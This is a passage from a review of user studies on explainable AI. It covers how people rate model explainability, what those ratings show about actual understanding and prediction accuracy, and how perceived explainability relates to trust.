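The students also did not see all of the random forest's trees, which Herm and colleagues suggest may be why it did about as well as a single tree. Following one of the forest's predictions in full would mean tracing a path through each of its 100 trees, which would take at least 500 questions if each were as deep as the single decision tree. The forest is a black box by Lipton's standard of simulatability, yet it received the second-highest rating on the heart data. The researchers also point out that an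 ensemble of models other than trees might have done worse.

Herm and colleagues explain the SVM's similarity to linear regression by saying that both "offer variable weights in the form of coefficients". This is true of the simplest kind of SVM, but they used one with a radial basis function, which compares a new patient with patients from the training data. Its weights belong to those earlier patients, so it has no single weight for cholesterol or age. A chart of feature weights for such a model requires an additional approximation, so users who rate the chart are not rating how the SVM itself works.

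The three groups of models therefore match what raters saw: tree diagrams, weights or nothing. Herm and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the ratings may be due largely to the design of the explanation rather than its content. A defender of the curve could say it was meant to describe how interpretable models are, which the opinions of medical students cannot refute, but those opinions do bear on the many articles that use the curve to argue that end users need explanations.

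A tree diagram could also have received its rating because a series of questions is actually easier to follow than a list of weights. The first experiment cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of its display because the two always changed together.

### One model with different explanations

In the second experiment, the researchers kept the model the same and changed the explanation. Another 98 medical students rated the neural network for brain scans, which was 89% accurate. They saw a scan, the network's answer and, except in the baseline condition, an explanation with a short description of how to read it. Five types of explanation were included:

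- **How:** areas that the trained network relies on in general
- **Why:** areas of this scan that were relevant to the prediction
- **Why-not:** areas of this scan that were not relevant
- **How-to:** changes to the scan, for example to its bright shades, that would lead to a different prediction
- **What-else:** similar scans and the network's predictions for them

The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 with a how explanation, 4 with how-to, 5 with why-not, and 6 with either why or what-else. The network was the same throughout, so the four-point difference came entirely from what the students saw. With a why explanation, the network scored higher than the decision tree had for brain scans in the first experiment. Different students gave those ratings, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how little a model's type determines its perceived explainability. Judged by ratings alone,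 the most accurate model would also be the most explainable once a picture was added.

Herm and colleagues' experiment tested which explanations users prefer, but not whether those explanations are faithful (whether they correctly describe the model). Users might have given the same rating to a highlighted area that had nothing to do with the network's calculations, as long as it looked sensible.

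Herm and colleagues think the why explanation for brain scans did well because it pointed directly at the tumour and matched the students' own view of its size and location. If so, a high rating could mean that the student agreed with the network about where the tumour was. An experiment could test this by including wrong predictions, or by moving the highlighted area to a different part of the scan. If ratings fell only when the highlight missed the tumour, and not when it misrepresented the network, students would be rating the diagnosis.

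The researchers' main conclusion about types of explanation is that end users prefer local explanations to global ones, but this depends on how they sorted the five types. They counted what-else as local and how-to as global. In a later study, Herm did the reverse, treating how-to as local because it concerns a change to one input. Under Herm's classification, the medians are 6, 5 and 4 for local explanations and 6 and 3 for global ones, so the pattern is much weaker. A safer conclusion is that the students liked highlighted areas and similar cases for the scan in front of them, and disliked a picture of what the network uses in general.

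Why-not had a higher median than how-to, but the difference was not statistically significant. Why and what-else had the same median, but their ratings differed significantly. Ratings of the how explanation varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.94 on a seven-point scale, so some students must have rated its usefulness well above the median.

### How far the results apply

Herm and colleagues list several limits of their study. The students were probably seeing many of these models and explanations for the first time, so their ratings record first impressions. Someone who used the "how" explanation every day might come to prefer it because it contains more information. The students also had as much time as they wanted, which doctors often don't have. Both datasets were medical, although the researchers had found similar results in earlier surveys on other subjects. Expectations about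 an algorithm's performance may also have influenced how explainable it seemed.

The most important limit is that the researchers did not measure whether any model or explanation helped the students do a task. They assumed, based on their earlier study, that perception, understanding and performance are correlated. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023), a dissertation that includes the earlier study, describes that study's evidence less confidently. Its English summary calls the correlation between explainability and comprehensibility "almost significant (with outliers)", while the German one calls it mostly significant.

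The same four researchers studied a wider range of tasks in *A social evaluation of the perceived goodness of explainability in machine learning* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021). They applied six common algorithms to four public datasets and surveyed potential end users. The type of problem affected how good the explanations seemed, which agrees with the difference between heart data and brain scans. A single ranking of algorithms, whether from theory or a survey, will therefore not hold for every task.

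Trustworthiness was the most important factor that Wanner and colleagues measured, and it correlated strongly with the ratings of explainability. Better explanations may have made the models seem more trustworthy, but trust in a model could also have raised its explainability rating, or people could have based both ratings on one general impression.

### Mental effort

Herm and colleagues suggest that users prefer explanations that take less effort to process, but they did not measure effort. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, tested the idea with 246 medical students and the same five types of explanation. Each student looked at six chest X-rays, one for each type and one without an explanation, and decided whether the patient had COVID-19. They then rated the mental effort this took, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The model being explained was a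 neural network with an accuracy of 96%.

The table sets the results beside the ratings from the experiment with brain scans.

| Explanation | Median rating (brain scans) | Median effort (X-rays) | Correct answers (X-rays) | Average time (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How | 3 | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| How-to | 4 | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Why-not | 5 | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
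| What-else | 6 | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why | 6 | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Explanations with higher ratings generally took less effort. The rank correlation between the two columns of medians is −0.88, but it is based on only six pairs and on two groups of students who looked at different kinds of image. The exception is what-else, which students in the earlier experiment rated as highly as why, although it took more effort than why-not and more time than any other explanation. People may find the extra information worth the work of comparing several X-rays.

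Students also gave more correct answers with the explanations that took less effort. Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and performance, with a p-value of 0.024. That p-value matches a calculation with seven data points, one for each level of the effort scale, and would be far smaller if the correlation were based on all 1,476 individual answers. Averages usually correlate much more strongly than individual answers, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well one student's effort predicts that student's answer. Students who reported extremely low effort did not have the best results, and Herm suggests that people may become careless when a task feels too easy.

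It is also unclear why the explanations helped. Without one, students were right 49% of the time, which is about chance, so they had little basis for judging whether a highlighted area of an X-ray made sense. Because the network was nearly always right, a student who guessed its answer from the picture and copied it would do very well. Herm did not measure reliance, but warns that the short times and high scores for the simplest explanations could indicate overreliance.

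Another problem is that each type of explanation appeared with only two X-rays, one from an infected patient and one from a healthy patient. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but with so few images, one unusually clear X-ray could raise the score for a whole type of explanation. A stronger design would pair each type with many X-rays.

Explanations have not always saved users effort in other studies. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, cites an earlier experiment in which cognitive load did not differ significantly between people who received explanations and those who saw only the AI's output. It also notes that overly complex explanations can increase the demands on users. Herm's comparison was more favourable to explanations because students in the baseline condition read the X-ray with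 no visible help from the model.

### The user's background in AI

People with different training can rate the same explanation differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. All participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

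The robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced its actions, saying, for example, "I will move right". The third displayed numbers without labels. These were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible action was, and the robot always chose the action with the highest Q-value. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable their explanations were.

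Both groups ranked the numbers last for understandability. The AI students clearly preferred sentences that gave a reason to announcements that restated what the robot was visibly doing. People without an AI background showed no significant preference between the two. This may be a sensible answer to the question they were asked, because "I will move right" is easy to understand even though it explains nothing. A rating of understandability does not separate clear wording from insight into a decision.

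The groups differed most in how they treated the announcements and the numbers. Across all five qualities, the AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the numbers higher, and people without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the announcements higher. The AI students considered the robot with the numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. They had already taken exams on the kind of algorithm the robots used, but they could not have worked out from that what the numbers meant, because nobody had told them that these were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the AI students were more prone to it.

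The experiment also separates perceived explainability from faithfulness unusually well. The numbers were the Q-values that determined each move. The reasons did not include these values and came from a translation system designed to produce what a person might have said while making the same move. Participants preferred the reasons overall, which shows that an explanation can rank first without describing the calculation behind a decision. The result does not show that people reject faithful explanations, because the numbers would probably have done better with labels.

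Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so the top-ranked robot's explanations may have been only slightly better than the others, or the best of three poor sets. The two groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, because the AI students were university students in a technical subject, while the comparison group came from a website for paid online tasks.

The ratings of linear regression may also depend on the raters' background. Herm and colleagues suspect that some of their medical students lacked the knowledge to read the displays for linear regression and SVMs, and suggest that such models may be explainable enough for a trained workforce. If so, the gap in ratings between trees and weights is partly due to the students' lack of training, and a course in statistics might narrow it.

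### Adding text to a chart

A designer can add a text that tells users how to read the chart instead of training them, and language models can now write such texts. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online. Participants saw seven charts, including LIME and SHAP plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, once with a text and once without, and the researchers randomised which version came first.

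OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the texts from an image of each chart and some information about the model and its task. Each text described what the AI was for, named the type of chart, explained how to read it, interpreted the example, gave an analogy and ended with the practical implication. Without the text, participants saw only a description of the task and the data, the name of the type of chart, and the chart itself.

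After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with one statement about understanding the model and another about trusting its prediction. Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and average trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings of understanding increased for all seven charts, by 0.19 to 0.53 points. A smaller study in October 2025, which used texts by the older model GPT-4o, had found similar gains.

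These gains were modest and varied widely between participants. The average gain in understanding was slightly less than half the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes were normally distributed, about a third of participants would have rated their understanding no higher with the text than without it.

Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension. They did not ask participants to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about a chart, so the study cannot show whether the texts improved actual understanding. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and recommend adding comprehension checks and measures of reliance, especially where the stakes are high.

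The ratings without text give some support to this possibility. Four of the seven charts explained only a single prediction, and a heatmap of one circuit board shows very little about how the model works in general. The average rating without text was still well above the neutral point of 3, though some participants had already seen the same charts with texts. People seem willing to agree that they understand a model after seeing a small part of its behaviour.

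The gain in trust may also have come from reported improvements in accuracy rather than from understanding. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention any such improvements from the original studies. The text about the circuit board, for example, included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' rate of detecting defects from 82% to 93%. This is a good reason to trust the system, but a reader could accept it without looking at the heatmap. Herm and colleagues had withheld accuracy from their raters to avoid this kind of influence.

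In a statistical analysis, the increase in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. But participants rated both on the same page, and the researchers did not manipulate understanding separately, so they note that the analysis cannot show that one caused the other. They could test the role of the accuracy figures directly by removing them from half of the texts.

The study also did not include texts by human writers, so we cannot tell whether the gains depended on a language model or whether a short caption by the chart's designer would have worked as well. All the explanations in Herm and colleagues' second experiment came with such a description.

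As in the robot experiment, results varied with participants' background. People who used XAI tools more often gave higher ratings overall but gained less from the texts, perhaps because they already knew how to read the charts. It is hard to say how far these results apply to ordinary end users, because 59% of the participants reported using XAI tools at least once a week. That share is surprisingly high for people without specialist jobs, and some may have counted any AI program that gives reasons for its answers. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but the gains were about the same when Truss and colleagues analysed only this group.

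## Whether users who feel they understand can predict the model

If people who say they understand a model usually do, researchers could use ratings as an easier substitute for tests. Herm et al. and Truss et al. collected only ratings. Other experiments collected both ratings and test results from the same people, so researchers can measure how closely the two agree.

### Tests of demonstrated understanding

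The usual test is forward simulation, in which a participant's score is the share of their predictions that match the model's output. The researcher has to hide that output during the test so that participants can't copy it.

Researchers can also ask participants how a change to an input would affect the output. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed LIME or SHAP explanations to 46 people with technical backgrounds. The model sorted Boston apartments into three price classes, and one question was how a feature's value affected the probability of the lowest class. Jalali and colleagues call the ability to answer such questions "comprehensibility", a word that other researchers use for ratings. With SHAP, participants did worse on these questions when an apartment was near the model's boundary between classes. Seeing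 explained examples of the model's mistakes helped participants predict its output.

Researchers can also ask participants to state the model's rule in their own words or to answer comprehension questions about the explanation. The best sets of questions include some that participants cannot answer from the explanation, so that "cannot tell" is the correct response.

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing what someone with no understanding would get. If a model gives each of two outputs equally often, a participant who guesses on 20 cases will get 10 right on average. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, 6,196 have at least 16 right, so a guesser scores 16 or more about 0.6% of the time. A score of 14 or more is much weaker evidence of understanding, because about 6% of guessers reach it.

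People can also score above 50% by guessing. If a heart disease model flags only 20% of patients, a doctor who always predicts "not flagged" will score 80%. Medical knowledge can also raise the score. Suppose the model and the doctor are each right about 90% of patients and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor's own diagnoses will then match the model's output 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even if the doctor knows nothing about the model. In a trial by Jalali and colleagues, people similarly answered from their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

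Some measures that researchers call understanding do not test it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual gives one value, such as a maximum heart rate of 150 at which the model would not have flagged the patient. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 150 to 170. The 236 participants estimated house prices with intervals, points, feature importance scores or no explanation.

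In the first part, everyone saw the model's predicted price, and participants with interval counterfactuals estimated the true price more accurately than those with no explanation. In the second part, participants saw only the features of each house and estimated what the model would predict. The groups did not differ significantly.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals improve understanding of the model, but only the second part was forward simulation. In the first, participants could improve their estimates by staying close to the prediction on the screen. This would have helped, because in a later part they generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model. Intervals also significantly outperformed only having no explanation, not the other two kinds of explanation.

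### Ratings and accuracy when explanations get worse

Researchers struggle to vary the faithfulness of an explanation in an experiment because they rarely know exactly what drove a model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a model whose rule they knew. They generated time series, which were fluctuating lines of 200 points, and inserted a peak or valley 30 points long at a random position in each. They presented the classifications as the work of an AI, which put series with an inserted peak in Class A and those with an inserted valley in Class B. The lines also had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the inserted one by eye.

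Each line came with a heatmap of the areas that were supposedly important to the AI. For one group of participants, the highlighted area matched the inserted peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers moved it sideways until it overlapped only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley. At 70%, it covered 21 of the 30 relevant points and 9 irrelevant ones next to them. Even with a fully correct heatmap, participants still had to look at the line and work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

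The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each prediction. Then they predicted another 20 without feedback, described the pattern they thought the AI used, and rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Stated the rule correctly |
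|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Participants' accuracy was significantly lower when heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2. Accuracy barely fell between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold above 70%. But participants in the 70% group were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

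The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 predictions right, while others stayed near chance. If all 51 had been guessing, we would expect fewer than one to get 16 or more. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Every group had a heatmap, so we cannot tell whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help.

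Ratings of understanding fell much less than accuracy. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% (about 18 of 48 people) in the 55% group. None of these people in the 55% group had scored above 15. They had seen the AI's answer after each of their 20 practice predictions, so they had some evidence that they could not predict it.

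Across conditions, the five ratings had average correlations with accuracy of at most 0.24, although they correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83. When heatmaps were fully correct, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43, so even the rating most closely related to accuracy accounted for only about 18% of the variation in it.

The low correlations in the worst two groups are not very surprising. If everyone guesses, scores differ only by luck, so they should not correlate with any rating except by chance. Guessing on 20 trials gives a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the 55% group's standard deviation was only slightly higher. The 85% group's correlations are more informative because some of its members did predict well. Most of those correlations were still close to zero.

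Baer and colleagues also split the group with fully correct heatmaps by score. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy among the 23 good predictors, but hardly at all among the other 28. If this holds up in larger samples, ratings are less informative about weaker predictors, who most need help.

The two tests of understanding also gave different results for some people. Of the 23 good predictors, 12 could state the rule, 9 described a different one, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have known the rule but found it hard to describe an abstract shape. Others may have learned to associate a shape under the highlighting with a letter, without knowing what the AI was doing. Most people in this group who could state the rule were good predictors (12 of 14), but only 8 of 17 were in the 85% group.

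Some participants probably struggled with the format. Across all four groups, 23 described only the heatmap, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas, and did not mention the line underneath.

### Feeling able to predict a system

A statement about understanding an AI covers more than a prediction test does, which could explain why the two match so poorly. In their second study, Schuff and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving their perceived predictability scale to 200 online workers who had just tried to predict what a working system would do.

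The system classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It looked up a score for each word, added up the scores, and classified the review as positive if the total was above zero. Since this was the whole model, the word scores were a fully faithful explanation. It made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Not bad!" as negative. It also classified "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive.

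Participants studied 20 example reviews, half of which the system had misclassified, and then predicted its output for 20 new sentences. The system also misclassified half of these, so a participant who only judged whether each sentence was favourable would have scored 50% on the standard version.

Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the word scores as a heatmap over the text, and some saw the same scores as a bar chart. Half the participants in each of these conditions could also type in their own sentences and see the result. Two more groups of 25 saw versions of the system that added random noise to the word scores, with no explanation.

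Participants who did not try their own sentences rated the system about 0.3 points more predictable on the seven-point scale with heatmaps than with bar charts. This difference disappeared among those who did try their own sentences. The format had no significant effect on how accurately participants predicted the system. Schuff and colleagues do not know whether heatmaps made people too confident or bar charts made them too cautious, but they suggest that people may underestimate the values shown by bars.

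Randomness, by contrast, made participants' predictions significantly less accurate but did not significantly change how predictable the system felt. The drop in accuracy was partly unavoidable, because nobody can predict noise. Participants had some opportunity to notice the randomness, since two of the example sentences appeared twice and a noisy system could classify the same sentence differently each time.

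When Schuff and colleagues validated their scale with coloured shapes, people clearly did notice inconsistent behaviour. They think the results differed because nobody has expectations about which class an orange triangle belongs to. Most people have an opinion about whether "Tasty food!" is a favourable review, and they may mistake that opinion for knowledge of the system.

The analysis behind both findings about ratings adjusted for scores on the SIPA scale, which overlaps heavily with the scale for perceived predictability. If noise had lowered both scores, the analysis could have attributed the drop in perceived predictability to SIPA and found no separate effect of noise. With only 25 people in each noisy group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

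### A correlation near zero and a significant regression

The same study's results seem to conflict on whether people who feel able to predict the system actually can. The simple correlation between perceived predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. But in a regression that included trust and several other variables, people with higher perceived predictability were significantly more accurate, and those with higher trust were less accurate.

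These results are compatible because perceived predictability and trust correlated at 0.56, and their relationships with accuracy ran in opposite directions. In a simple regression with only these two predictors, the standardised coefficient for perceived predictability is

β = (r₁ − r₂ r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is its correlation with accuracy, r₂ is the correlation between trust and accuracy, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that r₂ was −0.20. The coefficient would be (0.05 + 0.20 × 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56²) = 0.24. The actual regression had more variables and allowed for curved relationships, but it can reveal a hidden association in the same way. Among people who trust the system equally, those who feel better able to predict it do somewhat better.

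The negative result for trust makes sense for a system that is wrong half the time. Participants who trusted it had probably missed its mistakes, so they would have predicted a sensible answer even when the system gave a wrong one. The relationship could easily be different with a more accurate system.

For most practical purposes, the simple correlation is more relevant than the one adjusted for trust. A hospital that surveys its doctors wants to know whether those who report high understanding can predict the model, and a correlation of 0.05 suggests that the ratings would hardly help. To adjust for trust, the hospital would have to give doctors a second questionnaire and work out how trust relates to accuracy for its own model, which would require testing the doctors' predictions anyway.

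Schuff and colleagues also emphasise that perceived predictability predicted accuracy, while accuracy did not predict perceived predictability. This does not show which one influences the other. They collected both measures from the same people in one session, and the two regressions used the same variables with these two measures swapped. If the regressions had fitted straight lines, the test would have given the same result in both directions, so the asymmetry comes from the curves they fitted.

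Earlier experiments found similar gaps. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, who asked people whether an explanation showed them why a system "thought what it did". The answers did not predict how well those people anticipated the system's outputs. Also in 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found that trust ratings did not predict performance, and that people could prefer and trust an interface that led to worse results. Shymanski writes that Buçinca and colleagues were also sceptical of tests of people's mental models, because these tests did not predict how well people and AI performed together.

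### The illusion of explanatory depth

One likely reason for the gap is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People tend to believe they understand a topic much more deeply than they do. Explanations of single predictions could easily encourage this. A doctor who reads that chest pain raised one patient's risk score has learned something true about that patient, but may feel familiar with the whole model.

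According to Shymanski's summary of a 2021 study of explainable AI by Chromik and colleagues, people who received insufficient explanations of single predictions overestimated their understanding, especially if they were not experts in the subject. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test of it.

This suggests that researchers will get more realistic ratings if they ask for them after a test. But when Baer and colleagues and Schuff and colleagues did so, many participants still felt able to understand or predict systems they had predicted badly. Taking a test may not be enough if people don't find out how they did. Baer and colleagues gave no feedback during the test, so participants who were unsure of their answers could assume that most were right.

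### Explanations with no content

People may also be satisfied with an explanation because it looks like one. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people facing a small inconvenience accepted an excuse that contained hardly any information. Researchers call such explanations placebic, after the medical placebo. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to a system that recommended healthy choices. According to Shymanski, users considered the system more trustworthy when it gave a real explanation, and a placebic one had the same effect.

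Shymanski tested both satisfaction and learning in December 2025. The 189 participants had to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Waiting longer brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each one. A third received no explanation, a third a placebic one, and a third an "actionable" one with information they could reuse.

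The placebic explanation for someone who should wait until 70 was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation, the only one of the two that helps with the next scenario, was that the person would live a long time and should therefore file later to get larger payments.

On a later test without explanations, the choices of participants who had seen actionable explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 2.9 for those who had seen none and 3.1 for those who had seen placebic ones. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. It also earned significantly higher bonuses than the group that had seen no explanations, although the difference in their average errors was not quite significant. Satisfaction with the AI agent was nearly identical in the placebic and actionable groups, and a statistical test ruled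 out a difference of half a point or more on the seven-point scale.

Whether survey ratings were related to test results depended on what the survey asked. Two of the three items on satisfaction with the agent were about enjoyment, which has little to do with learning, and the satisfaction score was unrelated to test results. Other items asked whether the explanations had helped participants understand the scenarios. This score correlated at −0.32 with test error, so people who felt they had learned more tended to make smaller errors. The score was also slightly higher for actionable explanations, but the study did not establish that the two kinds of explanation differed on it or that they were equivalent.

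The placebic group was also no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, contrary to what Shymanski had expected, so the results do not show that people are happier with any explanation than with none. In the test, people chose the best age to claim a pension, so it measured how well they had learned the task. An explanation could teach people about pensions without helping them predict a model that makes mistakes.

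### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

People who read an explanation correctly may still draw conclusions that do not follow from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models, which were decision trees and logistic regressions (linear formulas for yes-or-no outcomes), predicted a person's risk of chronic disease. All of the explanations were faithful to the models.

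Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a diagram or formula of the model, a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a counterfactual, and a decision surface, which maps how the prediction for one person changes as two features vary. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other.

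| Explanation | Correct on statements it settled |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Model diagram or formula | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations left open. They did best with counterfactuals, for which 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. A typical mistake was to conclude from a decision surface for glucose and body mass index that these were the two most important features. The surface showed only those two because the researchers had picked them at random from the model's features.

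Participants understood the decision surface and the feature importance chart most easily, according to both their ratings and their answers to the first kind of statement. They also over-interpreted these two most often. For feature importance and for the model diagram or formula, people who wrongly drew a conclusion from the explanation were significantly more confident than those who realised they could not draw one.

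Some of these errors may come from the test's format. People expect a quiz question to have an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions on average, although it was correct for four. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) therefore add useful evidence in *Explanation Navigator* by asking people to explain their reasoning.

In one study, researchers interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One of the explanations was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which shows how an applicant's score would change if one feature had a different value. All nine used the slopes or shapes of these curves to decide which features had mattered most to the current score. This inference can be wrong, because a steep curve only means that changing the feature would change the score a lot. An average payment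 record, for example, may have contributed almost nothing to an applicant's score even if its curve is steep.

More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers showed participants three explanations that together contained the answers to all the questions, side by side, but participants often kept using their favourite one for every question. The researchers then tried a chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation. Some participants still kept their original interpretation, since nobody had told them what was wrong with it.

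The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to fix this. If a user asks something that the explanation on the screen cannot answer, the chatbot tells them why it cannot and shows a different explanation that can. The researchers tested it with 316 people, who either saw an explanation alone, used a limited chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation could not answer, or used the full version. Participants then took a test without the chatbots. The table shows how often people recognised that the explanation could not answer a question.

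| Condition | Feature importance | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limited chatbot | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But some of the improvement may be due to time and practice, because people in the full chatbot condition spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who only saw an explanation.

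The ratings hardly reflected this improvement. People did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand after using either chatbot. When the explanation showed feature importance, those who used the limited chatbot gave it lower ratings for detail than those who had no chatbot, although they were much better at recognising its limits.

### Why researchers still need ratings

Researchers who use ratings can reply that a person's impression matters even if it is wrong. Schuff and colleagues make a comparison with research on teaching. Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more in classes where they participated actively than in passive lectures, but felt they had learned less because of the extra effort. Had the researchers relied only on the students' impressions, they would have recommended the wrong teaching method, but with only a test they would have missed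 a problem that could discourage students from taking part.

Usability research has found that people sometimes prefer the slower of two interfaces, and something similar could happen with explanations. If doctors find an accurate explanation confusing, they may stop reading it, and it will not help them however well it performs in a test. Designers therefore need to know which explanations work and which ones people are willing to use.

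This is a good reason to collect ratings alongside test results, but only if people's impressions affect what they do. The experiments in this section offer little evidence about whether they do, because they lasted a single session and paid people to look at the explanations. Schuff and colleagues came closest to observing voluntary engagement. In their study, 21% of the participants who could type in their own sentences to see how the system worked never did so. A study of doctors at work could record how often they open an explanation over several months and check whether those who rated it highly at the start keep using it.

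## How perceived explainability relates to trust

Many researchers expect people who find a model understandable to trust it more. They usually reason that a clear explanation makes users feel that they understand the model and can judge it, and that users then conclude it is competent and trust it. For example, a doctor who reads that a model flagged a patient because of chest pain on exertion may see this as a sensible reason and become more willing to trust the model with the next patient.

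Users who feel able to judge a model can decide that it is bad. A doctor who learns that a model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia has good reason to trust it less. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) quotes Rudin and colleagues' remark that interpretable models "could also engender distrust". If explanations raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones, a study that averages over both could find no effect, even though users responded sensibly to each.

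### How surveys test the path

Researchers often test the path from perceived explainability to trust with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted to questionnaire answers. The model includes constructs, such as trust, that researchers cannot observe directly, so they measure each one with several questionnaire items. They draw arrows between the constructs to show which ones they think influence which, and a program estimates a coefficient for each arrow.

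A standardised coefficient of 0.4 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the first construct tend to score 0.4 standard deviations higher on the second, when compared with people who have the same scores on any other constructs with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the indirect association between the constructs at its two ends.

Shin (2021), in *The effects of explainability and causability on perception, trust, and acceptance*, studied explanations of news recommendations. Explanations of why an algorithm had recommended certain articles were associated with greater trust. Causability, or how well users could understand the explanations, was associated with emotional confidence. Shin treats causability as coming before explainability because it determines which properties of an explanation matter to users.

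In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) tested a longer path with 342 AI users in South Korea. About two thirds were aged 20 to 30, and three quarters used AI frequently or very frequently. Each participant chose one AI system they had used and rated their agreement with three statements about it for each construct.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
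| Perceived explainability → feeling of understanding | 0.349 |
| Perceived transparency → feeling of understanding | 0.297 |
| Feeling of understanding → trust | 0.388 |
| Perceived accuracy → trust | 0.492 |
| Trust → belief that one's trust is well calibrated | 0.631 |
| Belief that one's trust is well calibrated → self-reported reliance | 0.600 |

Trust is well calibrated if it matches how well the system performs. Rehman did not measure performance, so the last two rows are about users' belief that their trust is justified. People who trust a system too much may hold this belief as firmly as anyone else.

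The indirect association between perceived explainability and trust, through understanding, is 0.349 × 0.388 = 0.135. Extending the path to reliance reduces it to 0.051. Perceived explainability was more strongly associated with understanding among participants who said they knew more about AI in general. The coefficient was 0.541 for people one standard deviation above average in self-reported knowledge and 0.156 for people one standard deviation below.

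Trust was more strongly associated with perceived accuracy than with understanding. Rehman concludes that users care more about whether a system seems accurate than about whether they feel they understand it. The difference between the two coefficients is less certain than either coefficient. If their errors were independent, the difference would be about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

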